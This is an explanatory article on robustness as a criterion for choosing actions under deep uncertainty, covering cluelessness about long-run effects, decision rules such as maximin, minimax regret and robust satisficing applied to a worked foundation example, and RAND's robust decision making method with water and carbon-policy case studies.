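# Robustness as a criterion for choosing actions whose long-run effects may be good or bad

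## The problem of not knowing whether an action helps or harms

Robustness is a proposed criterion for choosing among actions whose total consequences nobody can predict. An action is robust if it performs acceptably across a stated range of models, probability assignments or values. A model here is any way of working out what an action leads to and how good that is, such as a scenario, a simulation or a line of argument. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems, have discussed the criterion since the 1970s, and some climate policy analysts use versions of it. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), assesses it as a norm for policies whose effects may last hundreds or thousands of years. Over such periods, it is often uncertain whether a policy will do good or harm, as well as how much.

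### Sign and baseline

The sign of an action is positive if its total effect is better than that of a stated alternative, called the baseline, and negative if it is worse. The baseline is usually doing nothing. If a driver leaves the motorway to escape a queue and only travel time matters, the detour has a positive sign when it gets the driver home earlier than staying in the queue would have, and a negative sign when it gets the driver home later. The sign can change with the baseline, since a detour that is ten minutes faster than the queue may still be twenty minutes slower than the train. The driver can at least check the sign roughly by looking up afterwards how fast the queue moved.

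Nobody can check an action's effects over centuries. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), takes the example of a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes free mosquito nets. Compared with keeping the money, the first effect is plainly good, since fewer children die. But each survivor adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may go on to have children, while parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) reports that many studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. It would put more strain on resources and wild habitats, but it would probably produce more inventions, and on some moral views a further life worth living is good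 in itself. With both questions open, the population effect could be good or bad. Greaves thinks that the knock-on effects may well be far larger than the benefit to the children.

This doubt differs from doubt about how much good the nets do. In 2018 figures that Mogensen cites, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that a benefit as great as averting one young child's death costs between $757 and $3,197. A donor who learned the true figure might give more, give less or pick another charity, but the nets do good at every figure in the range. Depending on the answer to the population question, the nets could do more harm than good. A donor who is unsure whether the nets help or harm can't become more confident by giving more, since a larger donation increases the possible harm along with the possible good.

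### Cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate grounds for saying which of two actions has the better total consequences. Greaves describes a simple form and argues that it is harmless. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays both people by a few seconds, which shifts other people's journeys and chance meetings and, before long, which children they conceive. Those children will do things that matter far more than one road crossing. No one can count on these effects to cancel out. If an action has *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the expected distance of their sum from zero grows roughly as the square root of *n*. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping will turn out better than walking on. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in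 which walking on does. Greaves concludes that the two stories deserve equal probability, so they do not affect the comparison, and the choice depends only on the help itself.

Malaria nets are a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. In such cases, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think that those of the alternative do, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with arguments that it has too few, so they do not cancel out as the two dictator stories do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

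Mogensen retells a story from a priest, Max Tremmel, who recalled that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, claimed to have saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. This is probably an example of simple cluelessness, because nobody at the time had a reason to expect worse from this child than from another. The forum post *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* (2026) asks for a case where people had good grounds for a confident positive estimate and then, after some new consideration, for a confident negative one. The clearest cases the poster knew of, including the Hitler rescue, seemed to be simple ones. The case for complex cluelessness therefore rests mainly on unresolved arguments about particular actions, and less on known examples of a confident estimate being reversed.

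Mogensen concludes from those arguments that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the mosquito nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that spends about $7,500 on each treat for a seriously ill child. His reason is that a health project will presumably change the probability of human extinction by some minute amount, and nobody knows in which direction. So many future lives are possible that a shift of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point could outweigh everything else in the calculation. The argument depends on a permissive decision rule and on evidence so ambiguous that reasonable probabilities can favour either charity. Mogensen concedes that the claim about the evidence rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual ranking of charities is right, but he lacks a decision theory that supports that ranking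 without understating the uncertainty.

There is also reason to doubt that the problem is as deep as it feels. Greaves points out that choosing a degree course, having children and giving up caffeine all involve good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Either donors are too troubled by the same predicament, or philosophers have not yet found how the charitable cases differ. In August 2026 a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, drew 76 essays against a recent argument for cluelessness. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is at most modest evidence for the argument, since one judge had written the argument and another was Mogensen.

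### Probabilities that the evidence does not settle

Uncertainty about outcomes does not by itself prevent a reasoned choice. The standard method is to compare actions by expected value, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. If an action has possible outcomes worth *v*₁ to *vₙ*, with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *pₙvₙ*.

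Suppose an action will produce either a gain of 100 or a loss of 50. If the probability of the gain is *p*, the expected value is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 50. This is positive whenever *p* is above one third. Someone who knows that *p* is one half can calculate an expected value of 25 and go ahead, even though the action may turn out badly.

The difficulty begins when the evidence does not settle the value of *p*. It might rule out values below 0.2 and above 0.5 but give no reason to favour any value in between. Many philosophers would then describe a reasonable person's opinion with a probability set, which contains all the probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out. In the example, the expected value now ranges from −20 to 25, and whether it is positive or negative depends on which assignment one uses. On the account that Greaves explores, complex cluelessness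 is a situation of this kind, in which different assignments in the set give different actions the highest expected value.

A sceptic can reply that people should settle on a best guess. Two people with the same evidence might guess differently, but each would then have an expected value to act on. The philosopher John Broome gave similar advice about climate policy in 2012. Mogensen and Thorstad set out the worry that the best policy on one person's guess may be disastrous in expectation on other probability assignments that fit the evidence just as well. Acting on a best guess conceals how much the decision depends on that guess. This worry is the main intuitive motive for looking at robustness.

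Policy analysts use a broader notion, deep uncertainty. RAND, the American research organisation that developed much of this work, says on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a government can face deep uncertainty even when two of its ministries are each sure of their own conflicting forecasts. The uncertainty is deeper still when people fail even to conceive of some relevant possibilities, which philosophers and economists call unawareness.

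### Three forms of robustness

The proposal is to prefer an action that does acceptably well on many estimates over the one that is best on a single estimate. It takes three forms, which roughly match the items in RAND's definition. Mogensen and Thorstad find all three together in the work of RAND researchers.

Robustness across scenarios is the most common kind. An analyst lists many ways the future might go, works out how each action would do in each, and looks for an action that does reasonably well in most or all. The analyst doesn't need to assign probabilities to the futures. For the mosquito nets, the list might include a future in which population grows, one in which it shrinks, and one in which foreign funding weakens a government's own health service.

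Robustness across probability assignments uses probabilities without settling on one assignment. The analyst calculates an action's expected value under each assignment in a set and asks whether the result is acceptable under all of them, or at least most. An action that is no worse than the baseline in every scenario cannot have a negative expected value, whatever probabilities those scenarios receive. But an action that does harm in one scenario can still have a positive expected value under every assignment that makes that scenario unlikely, so it can pass this test and fail one that requires it to do no harm in any scenario.

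An action is robust across values if it does acceptably under different standards for judging how good its outcomes are. For example, two people may agree on every population forecast and still judge the result differently, because one cares about total well-being and the other about the average. Mogensen and Thorstad set this form of robustness aside for simplicity, but it matters a great deal in arguments about the long run, where much of the disagreement is moral.

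In all three forms, "robust" means little until someone specifies the range of conditions. A flood defence may be robust across every rainfall forecast for the next 30 years but useless against a rise in sea level, which those forecasts leave out. "Acceptably" also needs a definition, and different definitions can favour different actions.

### An example with five models

A hypothetical foundation can fund one of three projects, P, Q or R, or do nothing (N). Its advisers have five models, M1 to M5, and cannot agree on how likely each is to be right. The table gives imaginary scores for each option, in units of value relative to doing nothing.

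| Option | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 100 | 60 | −10 | −20 | −50 |
| Q | 20 | 15 | 12 | 5 | −15 |
| R | −5 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| N (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five models might be different scenarios, or one forecast combined with five moral views. Putting them all on one scale is a substantial assumption, especially where they differ in values, because someone has to decide how much good according to one moral view equals a unit of good according to another.

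P does very well in M1 and M2 and does harm in the other three models. Q does moderate good in every model except M5, where it does harm. R does a little harm in M1, the model most favourable to P and Q, and some good in the rest. Q also shows that an action can be robust in one sense but not in another. It fails a test that allows no harm in any scenario. But it scores at least 5 in each of the other four models, so if M5 has a probability below one quarter, Q has a positive expected value however the remaining probability is divided among them.

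N scores zero throughout because it is the baseline. Doing nothing still has consequences. If Q were the baseline, N would score −20, −15, −12, −5 and 15.

No action is positive in all five models, so a foundation that required this would have to reject P, Q, R and N. Because it has to choose one of them, it needs a weaker standard, and the plausible standards do not all lead to the same choice.

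## Rules for comparing actions across models

Decision theorists have several rules for weighing a good result in one model against a bad result in another. On the foundation's scores, P ranks first under two of the best-known rules, while Q, R or N ranks first under others. The table below gives each option's figure under each rule.

| Figure used by the rule | P | Q | R | N | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
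| Average score (highest wins) | 16 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 0 | P |
| Largest regret (lowest wins) | 56 | 80 | 105 | 100 | P |
| Worst score (highest wins) | −50 | −15 | −5 | 0 | N |
| Models in which it is the best option | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | R |
| Models in which it scores at least 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Q |
| Models in which it is positive (all five needed) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | none |

### Rules that use only the scores

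Write *v*(*a*, *m*) for the score of action *a* in model *m*. The equal-weight average treats all five models as equally likely, on the ground that nobody has a reason to favour one over another:

average(*a*) = [*v*(*a*, M1) + *v*(*a*, M2) + … + *v*(*a*, M5)] / 5.

P has the higher average because its scores of 100 and 60 outweigh three losses. This result depends heavily on M1. If P scored less than 57 there, Q would have the higher average, even with the other four models unchanged.

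Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced, looks only at each action's worst score and picks the action whose worst score is highest:

worst(*a*) = the lowest value of *v*(*a*, *m*) across the models.

Maximin selects N, whose worst score is zero. It would still select N if P scored a million in both M1 and M2. Since the baseline scores zero in every model, maximin selects doing nothing whenever every other action does some harm in at least one model. For actions with effects over centuries, someone can nearly always think of such a model, so maximin generally favors inaction.

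Minimax regret, due to another statistician, Leonard Savage, counts missed opportunities as well as losses. Regret is how far an action falls short of the best available action in a given model:

regret(*a*, *m*) = (best score of any action in *m*) − *v*(*a*, *m*).

Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is P. P's largest regret is 56, in M5, where it loses 50 while R gains 6. Doing nothing no longer looks safe, because its regret is 100 in M1, where P gains 100. R's regret in M1 is 105. Maximin and minimax regret therefore select actions at opposite ends of the table, although both are meant to guard against a worst case.

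Another approach is to count the models in which each action is best. R is best in M3, M4 and M5, and P in M1 and M2. Q is good in four models but best in none, so it scores zero. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that Starr's domain criterion, which dates from the 1960s and is often described as a rule of this kind, counts probability assignments rather than models. It gives equal weight to every possible way of dividing probability among the models and picks the action that has the highest expected value on the largest share of them. P has the highest expected value on about 60 per cent of these divisions, because its leads in M1 and M2 are so large that even a modest probability for those models is enough. Starr's rule therefore picks P, while the simpler count of models picks R. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, use the name "domain criterion" for a third measure, the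 number of scenarios in which an option meets a fixed standard.

That last kind of count is robust satisficing, the rule most closely tied to the idea of robustness. It sets a threshold *t* for a good enough result and picks the action that reaches the threshold in the most models:

count(*a*) = the number of models in which *v*(*a*, *m*) ≥ *t*.

With a threshold of 5, the rule selects Q, which reaches it in four models out of five. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, describe the rule as two questions: what outcome would be good enough, and which option produces it under the widest range of possible futures? Their example is a school-leaver choosing among half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to score each college on features such as its biology programme, social life and location, multiply each score by how much the feature matters, and add up the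 results. But the scores may be wrong, a seventeen-year-old's priorities may change, and nobody can predict the roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. The applicant could instead choose the college that would still be satisfactory if many of these estimates turned out wrong, which may not be the one with the highest total.

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for people who consider options one at a time and stop at the first that meets their standards. Simon's reason was that people have limited time and brainpower. Schwartz and colleagues argue instead that the information needed for a full calculation is unavailable, so their argument would apply even to someone who could calculate perfectly and had every option in view.

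No option meets the requirement of a positive result in every model. If the foundation relaxes the requirement to "no harm in any model", only N meets it.

### How often the rules disagree in practice

Real planning problems are a better guide to how much the choice of rule matters than invented examples, which can easily be designed to make rules disagree. McPhail and colleagues compared rankings in three cases: 72 options for Adelaide's water supply under 125 scenarios, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy under 28 scenarios, and 11 flood protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river under 3,000 scenarios. They calculated how often each pair of rules ranked two options in the same order.

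The equal-weight average and minimax regret agreed on between 89 and 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the case and the objective. Maximin and the average agreed on at least 90 per cent of comparisons for the lake and the river, but on only 41 per cent for Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans failed completely in their worst scenario, so maximin rated them equally bad and discarded all other information about them. Measures of how unevenly an option performs, rather than how well, disagreed with the rest far more often.

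Rules tend to rank two options the same way when one outperforms the other in most scenarios, and they must do so when it outperforms the other in all of them. This is somewhat reassuring for water engineers, but less so for a donor who cannot tell whether a larger population is good or bad. In the donor's case, the better option varies across scenarios, so the rules can diverge much more.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the rule to the problem. A city must not run out of water, so it makes sense to count the scenarios in which supply meets demand. If the main worry is paying for an unneeded desalination plant, regret is the better measure. Where failure would be severe, planners should give more attention to the worst scenarios. *How robust is a robust policy?*, a study of European energy policy, applies five robustness measures to the same problem and argues for using several together.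 Using several measures shows decision-makers what they are giving up, but it doesn't tell them which action to take when the measures conflict.

### Rules for probability sets

So far the foundation has either ignored probabilities or treated the models as equally likely. Suppose its advisers can narrow things down to two assignments. One gives each model a probability of 0.2. The other gives M1 to M5 the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so it is more pessimistic about P and Q. Under the second assignment, for example, the expected value of Q is

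0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0.9.

| Option | Equal weights | Pessimistic weights | Lower of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 16 | −10 | −10 |
| Q | 7.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R | 5.6 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q and R have a positive expected value under both assignments, although each does harm in one of the models. A foundation that required a positive expected value under every assignment would therefore choose only between Q and R.

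Worst-case expected value is the counterpart of maximin. It finds each action's lowest expected value under any assignment in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest. Here that is R, with 5.6. Maximin picked N, so using even rough probabilities changes the recommendation from doing nothing to acting. But how cautious the rule is depends on the set. Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that when people know so little that the set contains every possible assignment, worst-case expected value becomes ordinary maximin.

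Mogensen and Thorstad object that, under the rule, the assignments in between don't affect the choice. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well when markets behave as textbooks assume and about equally badly when markets fail often. One of them also does well in moderately imperfect markets. Intuitively, that policy is more robust, but the rule ranks the other higher if it is even slightly better in the worst case. Some theorists also object that the rule's recommendations can be inconsistent when choices come one after another.

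Two other rules do not try to name a single winner. They sort the options into those that a reasonable person may choose and those that such a person must reject:

- The Liberal rule allows an action if it has the highest expected value under at least one assignment in the set.
- The Maximal rule allows an action unless some other single action has a higher expected value under every assignment in the set.

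The Liberal rule allows P, which is best under equal weights, and R, which is best under the pessimistic weights. It rejects Q and N. The Maximal rule also rejects N, since both Q and R beat it under both assignments. But it allows Q, because no single action beats Q under both. P beats Q under equal weights and loses to it under the pessimistic weights, and R does the reverse. The Liberal rule would still reject Q if all the mixtures of the two assignments were added to the set, because at least one of P and R beats Q under each mixture.

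Troffaes gives a neater example of the same thing. A coin has a probability of heads somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent, and a gambler can choose among six bets. One bet pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. At every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected value, so the Liberal rule rejects it. The Maximal rule allows it because no one alternative is better across the whole range, and ranking the bets by worst-case expected value puts it first. A cautious gambler may well want a bet like this, and that is not obviously a mistake.

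Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that worst-case expected value, the Liberal rule and the Maximal rule all reject an action if another has a higher expected value under every probability assignment in the set. When the set contains only one assignment, all three recommend the action with the highest expected value. The rules can differ only when the assignments rank the actions differently.

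Mogensen's comparison of mosquito nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation relies on the Maximal rule, which is permissive. If some reasonable probability assignments favour the nets and others favour the treats, the rule leaves the two unranked rather than equally good. For Mogensen, the rule's main attraction is that it yields no preference where the evidence supports none. He thinks its most important fault is that it permits options like Q, which no reasonable probability assignment would recommend.

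The forum post *a note against the maximality rule* makes a second complaint. Suppose someone thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe lies between 0.45 and 0.65. Supporting the pause looks best at 0.65 and opposing it looks best at 0.45, so the Maximal rule allows them to support it, oppose it or ignore it. Someone who thought the probability was exactly 0.5 could also choose any of the three. The poster argues that the rule discards useful information, because most of the range favours the pause but only the two ends affect the answer.

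The complaint holds for the Maximal rule. Expected value changes in a straight line between two assignments, so an action that beats another at both ends of a range also beats it everywhere between them. The complaint applies less to the Liberal rule. In Troffaes's example, one bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails and is best only when the probability of heads is between 40 and about 67 per cent. The Liberal rule would stop allowing that bet if the middle of the range were removed. Still, neither rule depends on how much of the range supports an action.

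Mogensen and Thorstad make this their general objection. They picture the assignments as members of a committee. Under the Liberal rule, one member who thinks an action is best can force the committee to allow it, however many others expect a disaster. The Maximal rule is at least as lax, since it allows everything the Liberal rule does. The opposite extreme, which they call the Conservative rule, allows only an action that every member considers best, and on the foundation's two assignments it allows nothing. The complaint behind robustness seems to be that too many members oppose the action, but counting them may amount to assigning probabilities after all.

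Robust satisficing, in its version for probability sets, picks the action that reaches the threshold under the largest share of assignments. With a threshold of 5, R passes under both assignments, while P and Q pass only under equal weights. So the same rule with the same threshold picks Q when the foundation counts models and R when it counts these two assignments. Counting models gives M5 one vote in five, but the pessimistic assignment gives it a probability of 0.4, which puts Q below the threshold.

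Another way to measure robustness is to start from a best guess and ask how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Schwartz and colleagues favour this approach, which engineers call info-gap decision theory. Suppose the foundation wants only a positive expected value, and moves gradually from equal weights towards the pessimistic ones. P's expected value stays positive for the first 62 per cent of the way, and Q's and R's stay positive all the way. McPhail and colleagues leave such measures out of their comparison because the measures test robustness only near the starting guess. If people have no good starting guess, as in most arguments about the far future, the answer depends heavily on where they happen to start.

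### The threshold, regret and the baseline

Robust satisficing requires someone to decide what is good enough, and this decision can determine which option is chosen. The next table shows the number of models in which each option reaches various thresholds.

| Threshold | P | Q | R | N | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| −10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | R or N |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | N |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Q or R |
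| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Q |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Q or R |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Q |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | P or Q |
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | P |

At a threshold of 0, doing nothing is good enough by definition, so N wins. At 25, only P ever meets the threshold, and it wins with two models out of five even though it does harm in the other three. A high threshold therefore makes robust satisficing favour gambles, which is not what most people mean by a robust policy. Q wins or ties at every threshold from just above 0 up to 15, so the choice of Q does not depend on setting the threshold at exactly 5. But Q wins outright at 5 only because it scores exactly 5 in M4, and at 5.1 it would tie with R.

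A water company can base its threshold on how much water its city needs, but a foundation trying to improve the next thousand years has no such figure. It could use the good that its money would do elsewhere, but estimating that raises the same doubts about long-run effects. Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in the RAND researchers' work about what should count as small regret, and presume that decision-makers decide this themselves.

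The RAND researchers usually define "good enough" by regret instead of by a fixed score. If the foundation counts the models in which an option's regret is at most 30, P passes in four and the others in three each, so P wins. If it lowers the limit to 25, all four options tie at three models. At 10, R wins. Analysts also have to choose between absolute regret and regret as a share of the best available score. P's regret of 56 in M5 is 933 per cent of the best score there, which is its largest relative regret. The largest is 100 per cent for N and 105 per cent for R, and minimax regret now picks N instead of P.

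The baseline also matters for some rules but not others. Suppose the foundation already funds Q and judges the alternatives by how much better or worse they are than continuing. Q now scores zero in every model, and R scores −25, −13, 3, 5 and 21. Maximin picks Q, and would pick whichever of the four options served as the baseline, because none of them is at least as good as another in all five models. Worst-case expected value also switches, from R to Q. Under robust satisficing with a threshold of 5, Q falls from first place to last, and P and R tie with two models each.

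Changing the baseline does not alter the answers given by the average, minimax regret, the Liberal and Maximal rules, or either version of the domain criterion, because these depend only on the differences between options. For the other rules, a foundation could avoid the problem by scoring the total value of the future in each model instead of the change that each action makes. Maximin would then favour whichever action most improved the worst futures. If the future were miserable in M1 and comfortable in the other models, it would pick P. But the foundation would have to compare whole futures, which is much harder than estimating what one project adds.

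### Why aim for good enough instead of best?

Robustness and satisficing are separate ideas. Starr's rule also favours actions with wide support across probability assignments, but it counts the assignments on which an action is best, whereas robust satisficing counts those on which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing both rules with elections in which each probability assignment is a voter and each action is a candidate. Starr's rule works like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite and the candidate with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

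Under plurality voting, a winning option can lose if it is split into similar versions. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. If it is then split into two versions with different subsidy levels, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax alone wins by 40 per cent to 30 and 30, although nobody's opinion of it has improved. Under approval voting, most supporters of one combined policy would presumably approve of the other too, so the split would do little harm.

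The foundation could run into the same problem. R is best in three models and P in two, so R wins a simple count. If the staff wrote up R as three slightly different projects, each a little better than the others in one of M3, M4 and M5, then each version would be best in only one model and P would win with two. With a threshold of 5, each version would still pass in three models and Q would still win with four. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters even more for policy than for elections, because a single policy has any number of possible versions and how finely someone divides up the options is largely arbitrary.

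The argument supports robust satisficing only when the threshold is fixed. If "good enough" means "low regret", a new option can change the winner without winning itself, because raising the best score in a model also raises the other options' regret there. Suppose a fifth project scores 45 in M3, 15 in M4 and −60 in the other three models. Before it was added, P won by staying within a regret limit of 30 in four models. Now P and the new project each stay within the limit in two models and R does so in three, so R wins. With a fixed threshold of 5, Q would lead both before and after the addition.

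Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret measure that the RAND researchers normally use. The RAND researchers use it because today's decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in retrospect beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight than the danger of vote-splitting, and add that regret is a poor way to define a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they discovered that no available policy could have prevented it, although every policy would then have had low regret.

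This is a good argument against plurality voting but gives only limited support to approval voting. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods, which don't use a threshold, may be better than both. One traditional test of a voting method is whether it elects a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest, and supporters of approval voting say that it does so more often than plurality voting. In the foundation's table, R is that candidate, since it is better than P in three models, Q in three and N in four. The simple count of best results selects R, but robust satisficing with a threshold of 5 selects Q. Approval voting also stops protecting against vote-splitting if the threshold is so demanding that each voter approves only of a favourite.

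Another problem is that an approval vote ignores how far an action's score is above or below the threshold. If Q's score in M5 were −15,000 instead of −15, Q would still win at a threshold of 5, with four models out of five. A foundation worried about catastrophe could lower the threshold to −10, to count the models in which each option avoids serious harm. Q would then lose to R and N, but those two would tie, so the rule would rank a project that does good in four models equal to doing nothing.

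## Robust decision making, step by step

Every rule for comparing actions starts from a finished table of options, models and scores. Robust decision making is a method for building such a table, finding where a favoured option does badly, and then changing the option. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in 2003, and planners have since used it for water supply, energy, flood protection and national defence.

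The method grew out of an argument about what computer models are for. During the Falklands War of 1982, while the British task force was still at sea, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues in combat simulation to predict how the fighting would go. The colleagues declined, saying their models were for gaining insight, not for prediction. Bankes later described exploratory modelling, a way to use models that nobody can trust as forecasts. Analysts run a model many times on different assumptions to see which assumptions lead to which results. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that basing policy advice on predictions often undermines trust and gets in the way of good decisions.

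### The procedure

A conventional analysis predicts the future and then picks the best action for that prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe their method as running this analysis backward. It begins with a plan and looks for the futures in which the plan would fail. The steps are roughly these:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
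2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They record how each option does in each future, either against a fixed target or by its regret.
4. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. This is called scenario discovery.
5. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding things to monitor and responses to make.
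6. They compare the revised plans and repeat the process until the decision-makers accept the trade-offs.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of southern California, worked through these steps with RAND in 2007. Its existing plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. The analysts varied six factors and tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. They counted the plan as failing if its cost, including the cost of any water shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

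The plan did poorly when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, percolation into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Otherwise, it did reasonably well.

The agency then considered revisions. One kept the same first actions but added a check every five years, with further measures if the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large. That alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years. This version failed in 25 futures. A larger package of early measures would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. The analysts had no good cost figures for these measures, so the agency had to judge how much extra difficulty to accept. Most of the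 improvement came from being able to change course rather than from doing more at the start.

The foundation could revise Q in the same way. Q's one harmful result is in M5, so the staff might start the project, watch for signs that M5 is correct, and stop if they see them. Suppose that monitoring lowers the project's score by 1 unit in each of the other models and that stopping early cuts the loss in M5 from 15 to 1. The revised project scores 19, 14, 11, 4 and −1. Its lowest expected value under the foundation's two probability assignments rises from 0.9 to 5.9, slightly above R's 5.6. But it now reaches a threshold of 5 in only three models, because monitoring lowers its score in M4 from 5 to 4. The improvement also depends on a sign of M5 being visible early enough for the staff to stop.

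### How scenario discovery finds the failures

A patient analyst might spot a pattern among six factors by eye, but needs an algorithm when there are 17 or 40. A common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It treats each simulated future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertain factor, and searches for a box in that space where most of the points are failures.

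Suppose a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 futures. The first box contains all 1,000. For each factor, the algorithm tries cutting off a thin slice at either end, such as the 5 per cent of futures with the most rain or the 5 per cent with the least. It keeps the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures. If the wettest 50 futures include only two failures, removing them leaves 298 failures among 950 futures, and the share rises from 30 to 31.4 per cent. The algorithm then repeats the process on the smaller box. It is "patient" because each cut is small, so an early mistake does little damage.

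After many cuts, the box might contain 250 futures. The plan fails in 225 of them, which is 90 per cent of the futures in the box and 75 per cent of all the failures. Further cuts would raise the first percentage and lower the second. They might also bring in more factors, which would make the result harder to explain, so the analyst has to decide where to stop. A description that uses three factors and covers most of the failures is usually more useful to a planner than a nearly perfect one that uses nine. The analyst can run the algorithm again on the futures outside the box to account for the remaining failures.

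The box describes the simulations and doesn't measure how likely the failures are. It also has straight sides, so it fits badly when one factor offsets another, for example when extra rain makes up for extra evaporation.

In a good case, scenario discovery shows that a large disagreement depends on one or two assumptions. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. RAND's analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs to see whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money. The two factors that mattered most were the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to cover afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that Congress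 would pay the uninsured nothing. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about these payments would have reversed the conclusion.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) is an early application that shows the procedure in more detail. RAND researchers still teach from it. For example, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates the method with the same choice between policies.

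The question was whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy as well as tax carbon. Standard economics favours the tax alone unless markets fail in some further way. They may do so if the first users of a new technology help everyone else, by bringing down its cost and showing how well it works, without receiving anything for it. Robalino and Lempert compared three policies:

- The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and normally rises by 5 per cent a year, but drops back to $100 if the world economy shrinks.
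- The subsidy pays 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends when the technology has more than half the market, or after 15 years if it has failed to reach 20 per cent.
- The combined policy uses both.

Their model simulates a population of businesses that choose among energy sources with high, medium and low emissions. The businesses differ in how they weigh cost against performance and how much they dislike risk. They learn about a new technology by asking others who have used it, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it.

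The model has more than 40 parameters, and nobody had good evidence about many of them. Robalino and Lempert looked for combinations of parameter values that were consistent with what was known, instead of assigning probabilities. A combination had to reproduce energy market shares and emissions in 1995, and new technologies could not spread faster than a limit based on history. A search algorithm found 1,611 combinations that passed. Although all of them fitted the recent past, the model's emissions for 2045 ranged from about 3 billion to 92 billion tons of carbon a year.

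Even a fast computer could not make a comparison across 40 dimensions intelligible. The researchers therefore used a statistical analysis of the 1,611 combinations to see which parameters most affected the future market share of low-emission technology. They chose four and added a fifth for climate damage:

- how quickly costs fall as more businesses use the technology
- how much businesses learn from one another
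- how strongly they dislike risk
- how much their preferences differ
- how much damage climate change does to the economy.

They then ran the policies on a grid of values for these five parameters, holding the others at their averages. At each point, they measured each policy's regret in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

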